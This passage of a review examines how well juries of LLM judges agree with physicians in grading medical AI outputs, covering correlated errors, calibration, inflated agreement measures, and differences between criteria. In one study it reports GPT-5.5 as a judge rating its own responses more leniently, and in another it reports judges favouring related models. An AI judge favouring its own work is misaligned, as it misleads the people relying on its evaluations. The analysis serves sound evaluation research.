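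The jury of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. On two further datasets, the best judge beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error rates, and their combined verdicts were right about 94% of the time. The more elaborate weighting schemes that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the real jury and the simulated one. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

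Newer and stronger judges share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each judge picked the better response 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Combining their verdicts by vote gave 93.3% accuracy, about a point above the judges' average. On 300 pairs that tested safety, the judges averaged 71% and the vote scored 68%. That difference is small for 300 pairs, but the example with hard answers also predicts lower accuracy for the vote.

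A jury can help even when its judges are far from independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, used 21 combinations of models and prompts that were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, yet the jury outperformed every one of them. The best single judge often matches or beats a jury, but researchers need trusted labels to identify it. Without those labels, a jury at least protects them against picking a bad judge.

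There is little direct evidence from medicine on combining judges. In their scoping review, Li and colleagues found no study that quantified how errors spread through a system of several judges. The closest evidence is about answering medical questions, not grading answers. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), Qwen-3-32B, Gemma-4-31B and Mistral-Small-3.2 voted on clinical questions. The vote was slightly less accurate than the best single model, both when the models answered from memory (86.5% versus 86.9%) and when they had retrieved documents (86.0% versus 86.5%).

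### Wrong labels can look like shared errors

These measurements count every disagreement with the reference label as an error. If the label is wrong, the judges that are right will all seem to make the same mistake. Suppose each judge is right 97% of the time, independently of the others, but 5% of the labels are wrong. The judges will seem to be right 92% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.59. That is close to what Hossain and colleagues found for their three strongest judges.

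Hossain and colleagues checked for this by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation hardly changed. But the ten judges they used were built from small open-weight models (models anyone can download) and were wrong more than a third of the time. With judges that weak, a few wrong labels make little difference. Some of the 0.56 may therefore be due to wrong labels.

Wrong labels probably don't explain all of the judges' shared errors. Even where at least 80% of annotators agreed, Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Labels could be less reliable in medicine, though, because many studies have only one or two physicians per answer, and two physicians often disagree in the HealthBench data. When a whole jury contradicts a physician's label, another physician should check the answer before anyone counts it as a shared error.

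### Choosing judges that err differently

Using models from different companies does not always make their errors less correlated. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. But among the strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation much more, to only 0.07 between a strong judge and a small open-weight one. Adding five small judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed jury's vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a jury of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The effective number measures only how independent the judges are, so a jury of independent but poor judges can still be less accurate than a few good ones.

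Choosing judges for what they add to the others can work better than choosing the most accurate ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, began with juries of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. This raised the jury's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and their measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to medical exam questions, at each step adding the model that contributes the most new information. Both methods need questions with known answers, and neither can help where every available model makes the same mistake.

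At least one judge in a jury often reaches the correct verdict, but a majority vote can miss it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, while the majority was right on 84.3% and the best model on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so a correct minority could easily be outvoted.

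Shared errors also affect statistical comparisons between two systems. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but these aren't 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference between the systems in 79% of their simulated comparisons when they treated the votes as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once. A medical study with three judges and 100 answers should calculate its uncertainty from the 100 answers, not the 300 verdicts.

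## When do LLM judges and juries match physicians?

Although LLM judges share many errors, in several medical studies juries and some single judges agreed with physicians about as well as another physician would. In most of these studies, physicians had already guided the judging by choosing the facts to look for, writing the correct answer or setting detailed rules. Some of the highest figures also depend on counting near misses as agreement.

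### Looking for named facts

The best result for a jury comes from *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026), which tested LLM judges on discharge summaries at Stanford. For each of 30 hospital patients, a senior physician read the original discharge summary and picked three facts that any good summary must include. Most were diagnoses or changes of treatment, and a few were follow-up actions. A system built on GPT-4o then wrote a new summary for each patient, and ten LLM judges voted on whether each of the 90 facts appeared in it. Seven physicians independently answered the same questions, and their majority verdict served as the reference.

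Cohen's kappa between the jury and the physicians' majority was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.92). When Grolleau and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other six, the average kappa was 0.67 (0.49 to 0.83). The comparison is nearly like for like because both figures measure agreement with a majority of physicians.

The difference is only a few facts. The jury found about 65% of the facts in these summaries. If the physicians found a similar share, the jury disagreed with them on about 8 of the 90 facts, and a typical physician disagreed with the others on about 14. The interval for the difference in kappa runs from −0.01 to 0.29. This supports the study's main claim that the jury is at most 0.10 worse than a single physician, but it doesn't show that the jury is better.

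The result was weaker for summaries from a second system, built on DeepSeek-R1. The jury's kappa was 0.75, only 0.02 above the single physician's, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.11 to 0.15. Grolleau and colleagues again report a p-value below 0.001, but the interval extends past the −0.10 margin, which implies a p-value above 0.025.

Fewer than ten judges may be enough. On the GPT-4o summaries, a jury of three models (Claude 3.5, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1) also met the study's standard.

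The hardest clinical question in this design is which facts matter, and a physician answered it before the jury started. If nobody had listed a penicillin allergy among the three facts, the jury couldn't have flagged its omission from a summary. Grolleau and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend the method as one check among several.

The jury also looked for statements that contradicted the listed facts. In one case, a patient had switched from one blood thinner, fondaparinux, to another, apixaban, but the summary described apixaban as a new treatment. The jury flagged this, which is encouraging because the error hides the patient's earlier treatment and the reason for changing it. But the seven physicians judged only whether facts were present, so there is no kappa for contradictions.

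### Scoring diagnoses against an expert's answer

In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) gave a jury a less clear-cut task. Their cases came from VALID, a study of AI diagnosis at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. For each of 300 cases, a panel of two specialists agreed on a diagnosis, a differential diagnosis (the conditions that could have explained the patient's symptoms on admission) and their reasoning. According to *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, the main report on VALID, the researchers picked 161 of the 300 because AI models disagreed strongly with the ward doctors, so the sample is harder than normal hospital work.

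Each panel then scored one AI model's answer to the case from 1 to 5 on diagnosis, differential diagnosis, reasoning and safety. The panels also scored 30 of the ward doctors' diagnoses. Three LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, scored the same answers, and the jury's score was the mean of the three. The judges saw the answer and the panel's own conclusions, which they were instructed to treat as correct, but not the patient's record. For a human comparison, a second set of panels rescored 30 of the AI answers with the same limited information.

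Exact agreement was poor. The individual judges gave the same score as the first panels 20% to 32% of the time, and the second panels did so 30% to 37% of the time. Two raters choosing at random among five scores would match 20% of the time. The judges were also too strict, scoring about a point below the panels on average and rarely giving a 5. But they put the answers in a similar order:

| Compared with the first panels | Diagnosis | Differential diagnosis | Reasoning | Safety |
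|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, jury | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Rank correlation, second panels | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Weighted kappa, jury | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, jury after calibration | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Weighted kappa, second panels | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The jury's rank correlation with the first panels was higher than the second panels' on all four qualities, but the second panels' correlations come from only 30 answers. One of them, 0.40, has an interval from 0.07 to 0.67. Rouillard and colleagues therefore compared the jury and the second panels on the same 30 answers, resampling them 1,000 times. The jury's correlation was higher in 99.7% of the samples for reasoning but in only 76% for diagnosis. This is good evidence that the jury's rankings for reasoning were closer to the first panels' than the second panels'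 were, but much weaker evidence for diagnosis.

### What calibration fixed

Rouillard and colleagues corrected the strictness with isotonic regression, which replaces each of a judge's scores with roughly the average score that the panels gave to the same answers, without reversing the order of any two scores. For example, if the panels gave an average of 3.6 to the answers that o3 scored 3, every 3 from o3 would become a 3.6. Rouillard and colleagues repeatedly fitted the conversion on four fifths of the answers and tested it on the rest.

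For diagnosis scores, calibration reduced the jury's root mean squared error from 1.37 points to 1.00. Nearly all of that improvement came from correcting the jury's average strictness. The jury scored below physicians by an average of 0.89 points, and adding that amount to every score would have reduced the error to about 1.04. The rank correlation hardly changed, as expected, because calibration preserves the order of each judge's scores. Calibration can therefore correct a judge's harshness but can't help it distinguish good answers from bad ones.

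After calibration, the jury had smaller errors than the second panels on all four qualities. This comparison favours the jury, because Rouillard and colleagues had fitted the jury's scores, but not the second panels', to the first panels' scores. Calibration also narrowed the spread of scores by raising them towards the maximum of 5. In VALID, the gap between the best and worst average scores shrank from 29% to 13%.

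The jury did best at ranking whole systems. Its ranking of the top eight AI systems agreed with the panels' at a Kendall's tau (another measure of rank agreement, with a maximum of 1) of 0.78 before calibration and 0.82 after. Rouillard and colleagues also found no sign that judges favoured models from their own company. Answers from those models scored, on average, at most 0.04 points higher than others.

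### Are juries better at recognizing dangerous diagnoses?

Rouillard and colleagues report that the jury made severe errors 4.2% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the second panels. They counted a severe error when the first panel gave an answer a safety score of 1 or 2, meaning it could harm the patient, and another evaluator scored it at least three points higher.

These percentages come from very different numbers of answers. The jury's 4.2% fits 4 errors on 95 risky answers. The second panels rescored only 30 answers, including only two on which anyone made a severe error, so their 16.7% must be 1 of 6 or 2 of 12. Rouillard and colleagues calculated a 96.3% probability that the jury's true error rate is lower than the second panels'. Repeating their calculation gives 94.8% for 1 of 6 and 96.4% for 2 of 12, so 2 of 12 is more likely.

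Even then, the 95% interval for the human rate runs from about 2% to 48%, which includes the jury's 4.2%. A standard significance test comparing the human rate (2 in 12) with the jury's (4 in 95) gives a p-value of about 0.13. The study therefore doesn't establish that the jury is safer than physicians.

The jury's strictness also lowers its severe-error rate. A jury that scores every answer about one point too low will rarely rate a dangerous answer as safe. It will rate safe answers as dangerous more often, but the severe-error rate doesn't count those mistakes. The 4.2% rate applies only to the raw scores. Calibration raises scores, so the calibrated jury could have a different rate.

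The judges often made severe errors on the same answers. At least one judge made a severe error on 8 answers, and at least two did on 5 of those. The jury's mean score was severely wrong on 4. If the judges had erred independently at their individual rates, we would expect fewer than one answer with severe errors from two or more judges. o3 alone made 3 severe errors, so averaging its scores with those of the other two judges didn't reduce the number.

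Some of these errors weren't really the judges' fault. One panel gave a low safety score on the grounds that the AI had missed tuberculosis, although the AI had listed it. In another case, the score depended on how age affects stroke treatment, but the judges didn't have the patient's age. A third error looks more like the judges' own, because they focused on the correct final diagnosis and overlooked the risk from a wrong differential diagnosis at admission.

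### MedHELM's low standard

MedHELM is often cited as evidence that a jury can agree with clinicians better than they agree with one another, because the jury's agreement with clinicians was slightly higher (0.47) than the clinicians' agreement with each other (0.43). Twenty clinicians rated the responses, with at least two rating each one. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Agreement with clinicians (ICC) | All 56 responses | 31 clinical notes | 25 answers to patients |
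|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | 0.47 (0.10–0.69) | 0.31 (0–0.67) | 0.63 (0.15–0.83) |
| BERTScore | 0.44 (0.05–0.67) | 0.25 (0–0.64) | 0.67 (0.25–0.85) |
| Other clinicians | 0.43 (0.30–0.59) | 0.46 (0.20–0.95) | 0.52 (0.50–0.53) |

BERTScore also scored slightly higher than the clinicians. Because that metric can miss a dropped "no" or a wrong number, passing this test is not evidence of clinical judgment. On clinical notes, the jury's agreement was well below the clinicians', but the intervals are too wide to be sure which is higher.

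The 0.47 also makes the agreement look stronger than it was. Bedi and colleagues used a form of the ICC that estimates the reliability of two raters' average, and 0.47 on that form corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only about 0.31 between the jury's scores and the clinicians'. They also compared the jury with the average of at least two clinicians, but compared clinicians with one colleague at a time. If clinicians' scores correlate as weakly as the 0.43 implies, a clinician compared with the average of two others should reach about 0.51, slightly above the jury.

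The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026), accepts that 0.47 may look modest but argues that the figure reflects how subjective clinical assessment is. It also argues that the jury assesses medical content that text metrics can't. That may be true, but the paper's case-by-case results support it only weakly. The jury was clearly better than the text metrics on 32% to 34% of responses, and the metrics did better on 27% to 29%.

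The journal version better supports using juries to rank models. Bedi, Cui and colleagues tried seven combinations of three judges, and all seven picked the same best and worst models on 12 of 13 datasets. The rankings therefore don't depend much on which judges are in the jury, but clinicians might still rank the models differently, because the juries could share a bias.

### Two single judges with high agreement

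The highest agreement figures come from single judges. When o3-mini judged record summaries for Croxford and colleagues, it had an ICC of 0.818 with physicians. Collaco and colleagues cite this result in support of their own judge at the Mayo Clinic. The ICC compares the median of seven o3-mini runs with the median of seven physicians, which removes much of the random variation in both. It is therefore good evidence that the judge agrees with a group of physicians, but a single run would probably agree less well with a single physician.

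The Mayo Clinic judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.852 with physicians (0.823 to 0.882) when it sorted 1,285 exchanges into four categories. Its prompt contained a lot of the physicians' own judgment, in the form of the decision tree, worked examples, and rules for borderline cases such as questions about wound drains, medication and emergency symptoms. Collaco and colleagues refined the prompt on 132 practice questions, then tested it unchanged on real patients' questions.

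Those 1,285 exchanges came from only 112 patients, an average of more than 11 each. Questions from the same patient tend to be alike, so the interval around the kappa is probably too narrow. Agreement was also somewhat lower on one rare failure, in which the assistant answered a question it should have declined. Physicians found 33 such exchanges, and the judge gave 28 of them (85%) the same label.

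When this judge was stricter than the physicians, it was usually because the answer lacked detail. Of the 50 good answers that it marked as bad, 25 were relevant but not specific enough for the judge, for example about timing or technique. In another 10 cases, it marked the answer down for generic advice to call the emergency services. Some physicians might agree with these criticisms, so not every disagreement is a clear mistake.

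### How coarser scales raise agreement

Researchers can raise a judge's agreement with clinicians without changing any verdicts, by merging categories or counting near misses. In *POET*, Das, Kero and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to suggest eligibility criteria for clinical trials. GPT-4.1 also scored how similar each suggestion was to the real criterion, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (equivalent). It gave the same score as the clinicians on 112 of 145 suggestions, or 77%. Merging scores 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 raised agreement to 88%.

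The merger removed about half of the disagreements, but some of those were about distinctions that could matter. The rubric gives a 2 to suggestions that have the same general intent but differ slightly in scope, and a slight difference in scope can decide whether a patient is eligible for a trial.

The 77% agreement was also higher because it left out the cases on which the clinicians disagreed. Two clinicians rated 200 suggestions, and Das and colleagues kept only the 145 to which both gave the same score. On the other 55, GPT-4.1 could have matched at most one of the two. Over all 200, its average agreement with a clinician was therefore between 56% and 70%, below the 72.5% agreement between the two clinicians.

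*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon, reports that its jury agreed with clinicians 79% to 93% of the time. The jury used 102 criteria to score conversations between AI agents and simulated patients on six qualities, including safety and triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). But these figures measure "adjacent agreement", which counts two scores on the five-point scale as agreeing if they are no more than one point apart.

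By that measure, two raters choosing at random among all five scores would agree 52% of the time. If both used only 3, 4 and 5, they would agree 78% of the time by chance, which is close to the bottom of the reported range. A judge that gave every conversation a 4 would agree with every clinician who gave a 3, 4 or 5. Vatanparvar and colleagues say that their jury's agreement with clinicians matches or exceeds clinicians' agreement with one another. That comparison is more informative than the percentages alone, but counting adjacent scores as agreement makes any two raters look more alike.

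### What the successes have in common

Agreement seems highest on structured tasks. Li and colleagues' scoping review of 49 studies reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for semi-structured tasks and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The pattern is plausible, but these ranges mix different measures. The 0.47 is MedHELM's ICC, and the 0.71 appears to be a macro-F1 from HealthBench. MedHELM's clinicians also graded notes and answers to patients, which are not obviously harder to judge than the Johannesburg diagnoses. Elsewhere in the review, the range for diagnostic reasoning extends to 0.90.

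The successful studies made the task easier in different ways. The Stanford jury had a list of facts and two possible verdicts, and the Mayo Clinic judge had approved guidance, detailed rules and four labels. The Johannesburg jury had an expert answer, but it matched few exact scores on a five-point scale and did much better at ranking. Croxford and colleagues' judge is a partial exception because it scored most qualities from 1 to 5 without an expert's summary to compare with, although it had the patient's notes and a detailed rubric.

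Giving an LLM judge the correct answer doesn't always make its scores match those of experts. Genovese and colleagues describe a GPT-4o judge that graded answers to medical questions from 0 to 3 on six qualities, using 94 sets that each included the correct answer. With the first prompt, its scores differed from the experts' by an average of 1.20 points, about what random scoring would produce if the experts used all four scores equally often. Adding examples that experts had scored reduced the difference to 0.94, and a prompt with detailed scoring guidelines reduced it to 0.62.

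In most of these studies, physicians had supplied much of the clinical judgment before the LLM judge evaluated any answers. The results are good evidence that LLM judges can apply physicians' decisions to many more answers than physicians have time to read, but much weaker evidence that they can identify what matters in a patient's case without that guidance.

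## On which criteria do juries and physicians part?

Juries agree with clinicians much more on some criteria than on others. Agreement tends to be high when a criterion checks for something a reader can find in the text, such as advice to see a doctor, and lower when the judge has to decide whether an answer is biased, padded or too confident. This pattern is tentative because few studies report a jury's results for each criterion, and most of those have small samples.

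### Questions from Rwandan health workers

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. Its questions came from *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), for which 101 community health workers recorded questions in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, about typical patients. Local clinicians and five LLMs answered them.

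Six general practitioners from a Rwandan district hospital rated the answers to 524 questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria:

- agreement with medical consensus
- comprehension of the question
- knowledge
- reasoning
- irrelevant content
- omission of important information
- possible extent of harm
- likelihood of harm
- clear communication
- understanding of local context
- potential for demographic bias

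Rutunda and colleagues took most of these criteria from an existing Google framework and added or adapted the last two after consulting Rwandan experts. Two doctors rated each answer independently, then discussed any scores more than a point apart.

Williams and colleagues gave the same answers to five LLM judges, along with the rubric and four examples of human scoring. They counted a judge as matching the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs. They also built three juries, one with equal weights and two with weights chosen to bring the jury's scores close to the clinicians'.

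| Judge or jury | Criteria matched, of 11 | Leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed |
| MedGemma (a medical model) | 3 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Too harsh on 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Too lenient on 8 |
| GPT-OSS (an open-weight model) | 0 | Mixed |
| Jury with equal weights | 1 | Mixed |
| Jury fitted by squared error | 4 | Mixed |
| Jury fitted by absolute error | 5 | Mixed |

The equal-weight jury matched the clinicians on just one criterion, even though GPT-5 and Gemini leaned in opposite directions. Opposite errors cancel in an average only if they are about the same size on the same criterion. In the best jury, GPT-5 had a weight of zero, Claude 0.45, Gemini 0.38 and MedGemma 0.16.

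That jury matched the clinicians on one more criterion than Claude did, which is weak evidence for juries. Williams and colleagues chose the jury's weights using the clinicians' average scores on the same 11 criteria they then used to test it, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new questions.

The judges differed most from the clinicians on two criteria, demographic bias and irrelevant content. On demographic bias, nearly every judge gave all of the roughly 3,000 answers a perfect score, while the clinicians thought some were biased. No choice of weights can fix this, because a weighted average always lies between the judges' lowest and highest scores. On irrelevant content, every judge except GPT-5 was too lenient. Giving GPT-5 a lot of weight could bring the jury's scores in line with the clinicians' on this criterion, but it could also make them too harsh on others.

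The judges did better on two related criteria. They were less lenient about omitted information than about irrelevant content, and they didn't fail on understanding of local context as they did on demographic bias.

A preference for long answers may explain part of the leniency about irrelevant content. When an answer was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 3.4 with Gemini and 2.6 with Claude, compared with 1.2 for the clinicians and for GPT-5. The judges' prompt included an instruction to ignore length. Claude and Gemini together had 83% of the weight in the best jury, so its scores probably favored long answers too. But length can't be the whole explanation, because it affected MedGemma's scores less than the clinicians', and MedGemma was still too lenient about irrelevant content.

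The clinicians may not always have been right. Williams and colleagues found that they favoured answers written by other clinicians, with 2.65 times the odds of a higher score. Even so, Rutunda and colleagues report that the clinicians rated every LLM above other clinicians on average. Who was right matters less for demographic bias, because a judge that gives every answer full marks can't help identify the biased ones.

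Even where juries and physicians matched on a criterion, the match was only between average scores over many answers. On individual answers, LLM judges agreed clearly more with one another (average weighted kappa 0.53) than with clinicians (0.22), while the average between two clinicians was 0.32. All three figures may be low partly because most answers scored well, which leaves little variation to agree on.

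### The same judges in Kinyarwanda

The clinicians and judges read 108 of the 524 questions, and the answers to them, in Kinyarwanda instead of English. The gap between a judge's average scores and the clinicians' was wider in Kinyarwanda than in English by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5, 0.10 for Gemini and 0.05 for Claude, although Gemini's interval includes zero. GPT-OSS's gap was 0.13 points narrower. The two languages used different questions, so some of these differences may not be due to language.

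Juries were more stable than individual judges. GPT-5 became harsher in Kinyarwanda and Gemini more lenient, so their changes partly cancelled out, and no jury's distance from the clinicians grew by more than 0.06 points. This is the clearest benefit of combining judges in the study. However, the equally weighted jury changed least, and it had matched the clinicians on only one criterion in English.

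### Overconfident answers when information is missing

In Afrasyab's study, described earlier, the only criterion was whether a response acknowledged that information was missing or answered with unjustified confidence. The stricter of the two independent clinicians passed 52% of the 50 responses. All four LLM judges were significantly more lenient, passing between 66% (Grok 4.3) and 84% (GPT-5.5). The other clinician passed 70%, and only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than that.

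Afrasyab then compared single judges with several voting rules. The table gives Cohen's kappa with each clinician, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Who decides | Stricter clinician | More lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.45) | 0.40 (0.11 to 0.64) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.46) | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.66) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | 0.43 (0.13 to 0.66) | 0.27 (−0.02 to 0.47) |
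| Grok 4.3 alone | 0.55 (0.30 to 0.77) | 0.45 (0.19 to 0.65) |
| At least two of four must pass it | 0.30 (0.08 to 0.48) | 0.35 (0.07 to 0.60) |
| At least three must pass it | 0.39 (0.07 to 0.63) | 0.33 (0.04 to 0.55) |
| All four must pass it | 0.56 (0.27 to 0.79) | 0.38 (0.14 to 0.58) |

Measured against the stricter clinician's verdicts, requiring a unanimous vote to pass a response did about as well as Grok alone and much better than requiring two votes. But the advantage seems to come from strictness rather than better judgment. Measured against the more lenient clinician's verdicts, the unanimity rule did slightly worse than three of the four single judges because it failed 9 responses that this clinician passed.

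With only 50 responses, the intervals overlap too much to establish any of these rankings, and Afrasyab calls the comparison exploratory. A researcher without clinicians' labels also couldn't have known to pick Grok over GPT-5.5.

The judges agreed with one another most on the kind of response where they differed most from the physicians. Afrasyab checked whether each deletion had made the question impossible to answer safely. On the 30 responses where it had, the judges' average pass rate was 27 percentage points above that of the physicians' consensus, compared with 14 points on the 20 where the question was still answerable. Across all 200 responses in the experiment, the judges were unanimous on 88% of those where the question could not be answered safely and 65% of those where it could. Their unanimity was therefore a poor guide to whether they were right. Even the more lenient clinician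 failed 5 of the 31 responses that all four judges passed.

These subgroups are small and overlap with other features of the prompts. Many of the deletions cut a message off mid-word, which may have made it obvious to the physicians that something was missing. Afrasyab also classified the prompts alone and contributed to the consensus.

The jury did help rank the four models that wrote the responses. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, its own responses ranked second and it rated 14% of them overconfident, while the other three judges rated 30% of them overconfident. The full jury ranked GPT-5.5 third, and dropping any one judge left the order unchanged. The jury therefore corrected for GPT-5.5's leniency towards its own responses, but not for the leniency all four judges shared. Philipp (2026), in *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution*, also found that judges favoured closely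 related models, and concluded that statistical agreement with clinicians doesn't ensure clinical caution.

### Replies to users showing psychosis

A chatbot can harm someone with psychosis by treating a delusion as real. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no criteria for such replies. They ask whether the reply:

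- labels or judges the user
- validates the delusion
- embellishes it
- challenges it
- fails to suggest professional help
- gives other advice
- prolongs the conversation

Four LLMs replied to 16 messages adapted from published case descriptions, giving 64 replies and 448 verdicts. The jury's verdict was the majority vote of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 32B and Kimi K2. Its kappa with the human consensus was 0.74, almost the same as Gemini's 0.75. Qwen's was 0.68 and Kimi's was 0.56, so adding two weaker judges to Gemini made little difference overall.

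The jury's kappa was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the delusion. A judge can check the text for a suggestion to see a psychiatrist, but embellishment is harder to identify because the words can sound supportive. When one user described having special powers and being attacked by green shadows, Llama 3.1 suggested creating a "physical or metaphysical" protective barrier. A judge has to notice that this advice makes sense only if the shadows are real. The embellishment criterion is also broad, since it covers encouraging a delusion, giving advice in line with it and expanding on it.

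The overall 0.74 may overstate how well the jury agrees with physicians on individual replies. Suppose physicians find that 90% of replies meet one criterion and 10% meet another, and a judge always answers yes to the first and no to the second. Its kappa is 0 on each criterion but 0.8 when the verdicts on both are pooled. The seven criteria probably differ in how often replies meet them, so some of the jury's overall agreement could come from those differences.

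The figures for single criteria are imprecise because each rests on only 64 replies. If the humans and the jury each found embellishment in 6 replies and agreed on 2 of them, kappa would be 0.26. If they agreed on 3, it would be 0.45. The gap between 0.34 and 0.97 is probably real, but smaller differences between criteria may not be.

The study also doesn't show how well the jury agrees with clinicians, because Reese and colleagues used two raters who had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training. The raters agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.80), but psychiatrists might distinguish sympathy from embellishment differently.

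### Dietary advice and newer judges

Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues (2026) used more recent judges in *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*. Nine LLMs wrote diet plans in Turkish and English for 76 invented patients, many with conditions whose guidelines conflict. For example, diabetes guidelines recommend whole grains and legumes, but these contain phosphorus and potassium, which a patient with kidney disease may have to limit.

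The judges were GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium, and none graded a plan from its own developer. For each patient, they used a checklist with items such as a protein target of 0.55 to 0.8 grams per kilogram of body weight, and marked each item as met, partly met or not met. Another model settled some disagreements.

One dietitian graded 24 of the plans without seeing the judges' verdicts. She and the jury agreed on 271 of 300 checklist items, or 90.3%, with a weighted kappa of 0.87 (0.76 to 0.92). This is among the highest levels of agreement for any medical jury, but the dietitian had also approved the rules and item templates behind the checklists. The result is mainly evidence that the jury could apply her standards, and weaker evidence about whether a second dietitian or a physician would share them.

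The judges also had to list any recommendation that could harm the patient, a more open-ended task on which they agreed with one another much less. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.33 for whether a plan contained a critical safety problem. It was 0.79 for the checklist items, or 0.65 if a partial disagreement counts as much as a full one, which is the fairer comparison with a yes-or-no flag. The judges' safety verdicts were unanimous on only 45% of the plans.

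Even so, the majority verdict on safety was close to the dietitian's. She found a critical problem in 8 of the 24 plans, and the jury flagged all 8, plus 1 of the other 16. This is the opposite of Afrasyab's result, where unanimous judges were often too lenient. The dietary judges' mistakes may have differed enough for the vote to correct some.

A sample of 8 dangerous plans is too small to be confident in that explanation. The 95% interval for the share the jury catches runs from 63% to 100%. About 70% of the safety flags in the full study involved the three weakest models, so some of the 8 plans may have contained obvious errors.

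The jury and the dietitian agreed well on cultural fit in this study. On the 12 Turkish plans she rated, the intraclass correlation between her scores and the jury's was 0.95 for whether the foods were available and 0.80 for whether the plan replaced Western foods with Turkish ones. These criteria are fairly concrete, and the plans came from both very good and very poor models, which may partly explain the agreement. Göz and colleagues point out that a plan could score well by naming local foods and household measures, even if it didn't suit the patient's habits or budget.

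### Is there one pattern across the studies?

How specific a criterion is explains much of where juries and physicians disagree. Juries did well on whether a reply suggests professional help and whether a diet plan meets a protein target, but badly on whether a reply embellishes a delusion and whether an answer shows demographic bias. Specificity might also help explain why GPT-4.1 did so much better on HealthBench than GPT-5 did on the Rwandan answers. Williams and colleagues note that HealthBench's criteria are specific to the conversation and have two possible verdicts, while theirs were general and used a five-point scale.

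The studies also differ in their judges, languages and human raters, so other explanations are possible. None of the studies tested both a general criterion and a set of specific ones on the same answers.

A criterion's subject is a less reliable guide to disagreement. Safety was easy for the psychosis jury to judge when it meant spotting a missing referral, but the dietary judges disagreed about it when they had to find the dangers themselves. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, found large differences between criteria for a single judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored second opinions on difficult published cases from 0 to 3. After they tuned its prompts, its average error compared with physicians was 0.50 points for the management plan, 1.07 for safety and 1.67 for the final conclusion.

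An error of 1.67 is very poor, since a judge that gave every conclusion a 1.5 could never be off by more than 1.5. But the measure includes penalties, possibly for missing scores. The sample was also probably tiny, because the reported errors are consistent with averages of as few as six to nine ratings per criterion.

Bokov and colleagues also cite a much larger comparison by Shi and colleagues (2026), in which more than 400 physicians rated real, de-identified cases from several centres. The physicians' ratings differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. This is a reason for caution about replacing physicians, but how strong a reason depends on how the ratings differed. Calibration could correct AI evaluators that were consistently harsher or more lenient than physicians, but not ones that disagreed with them about which answers were better.

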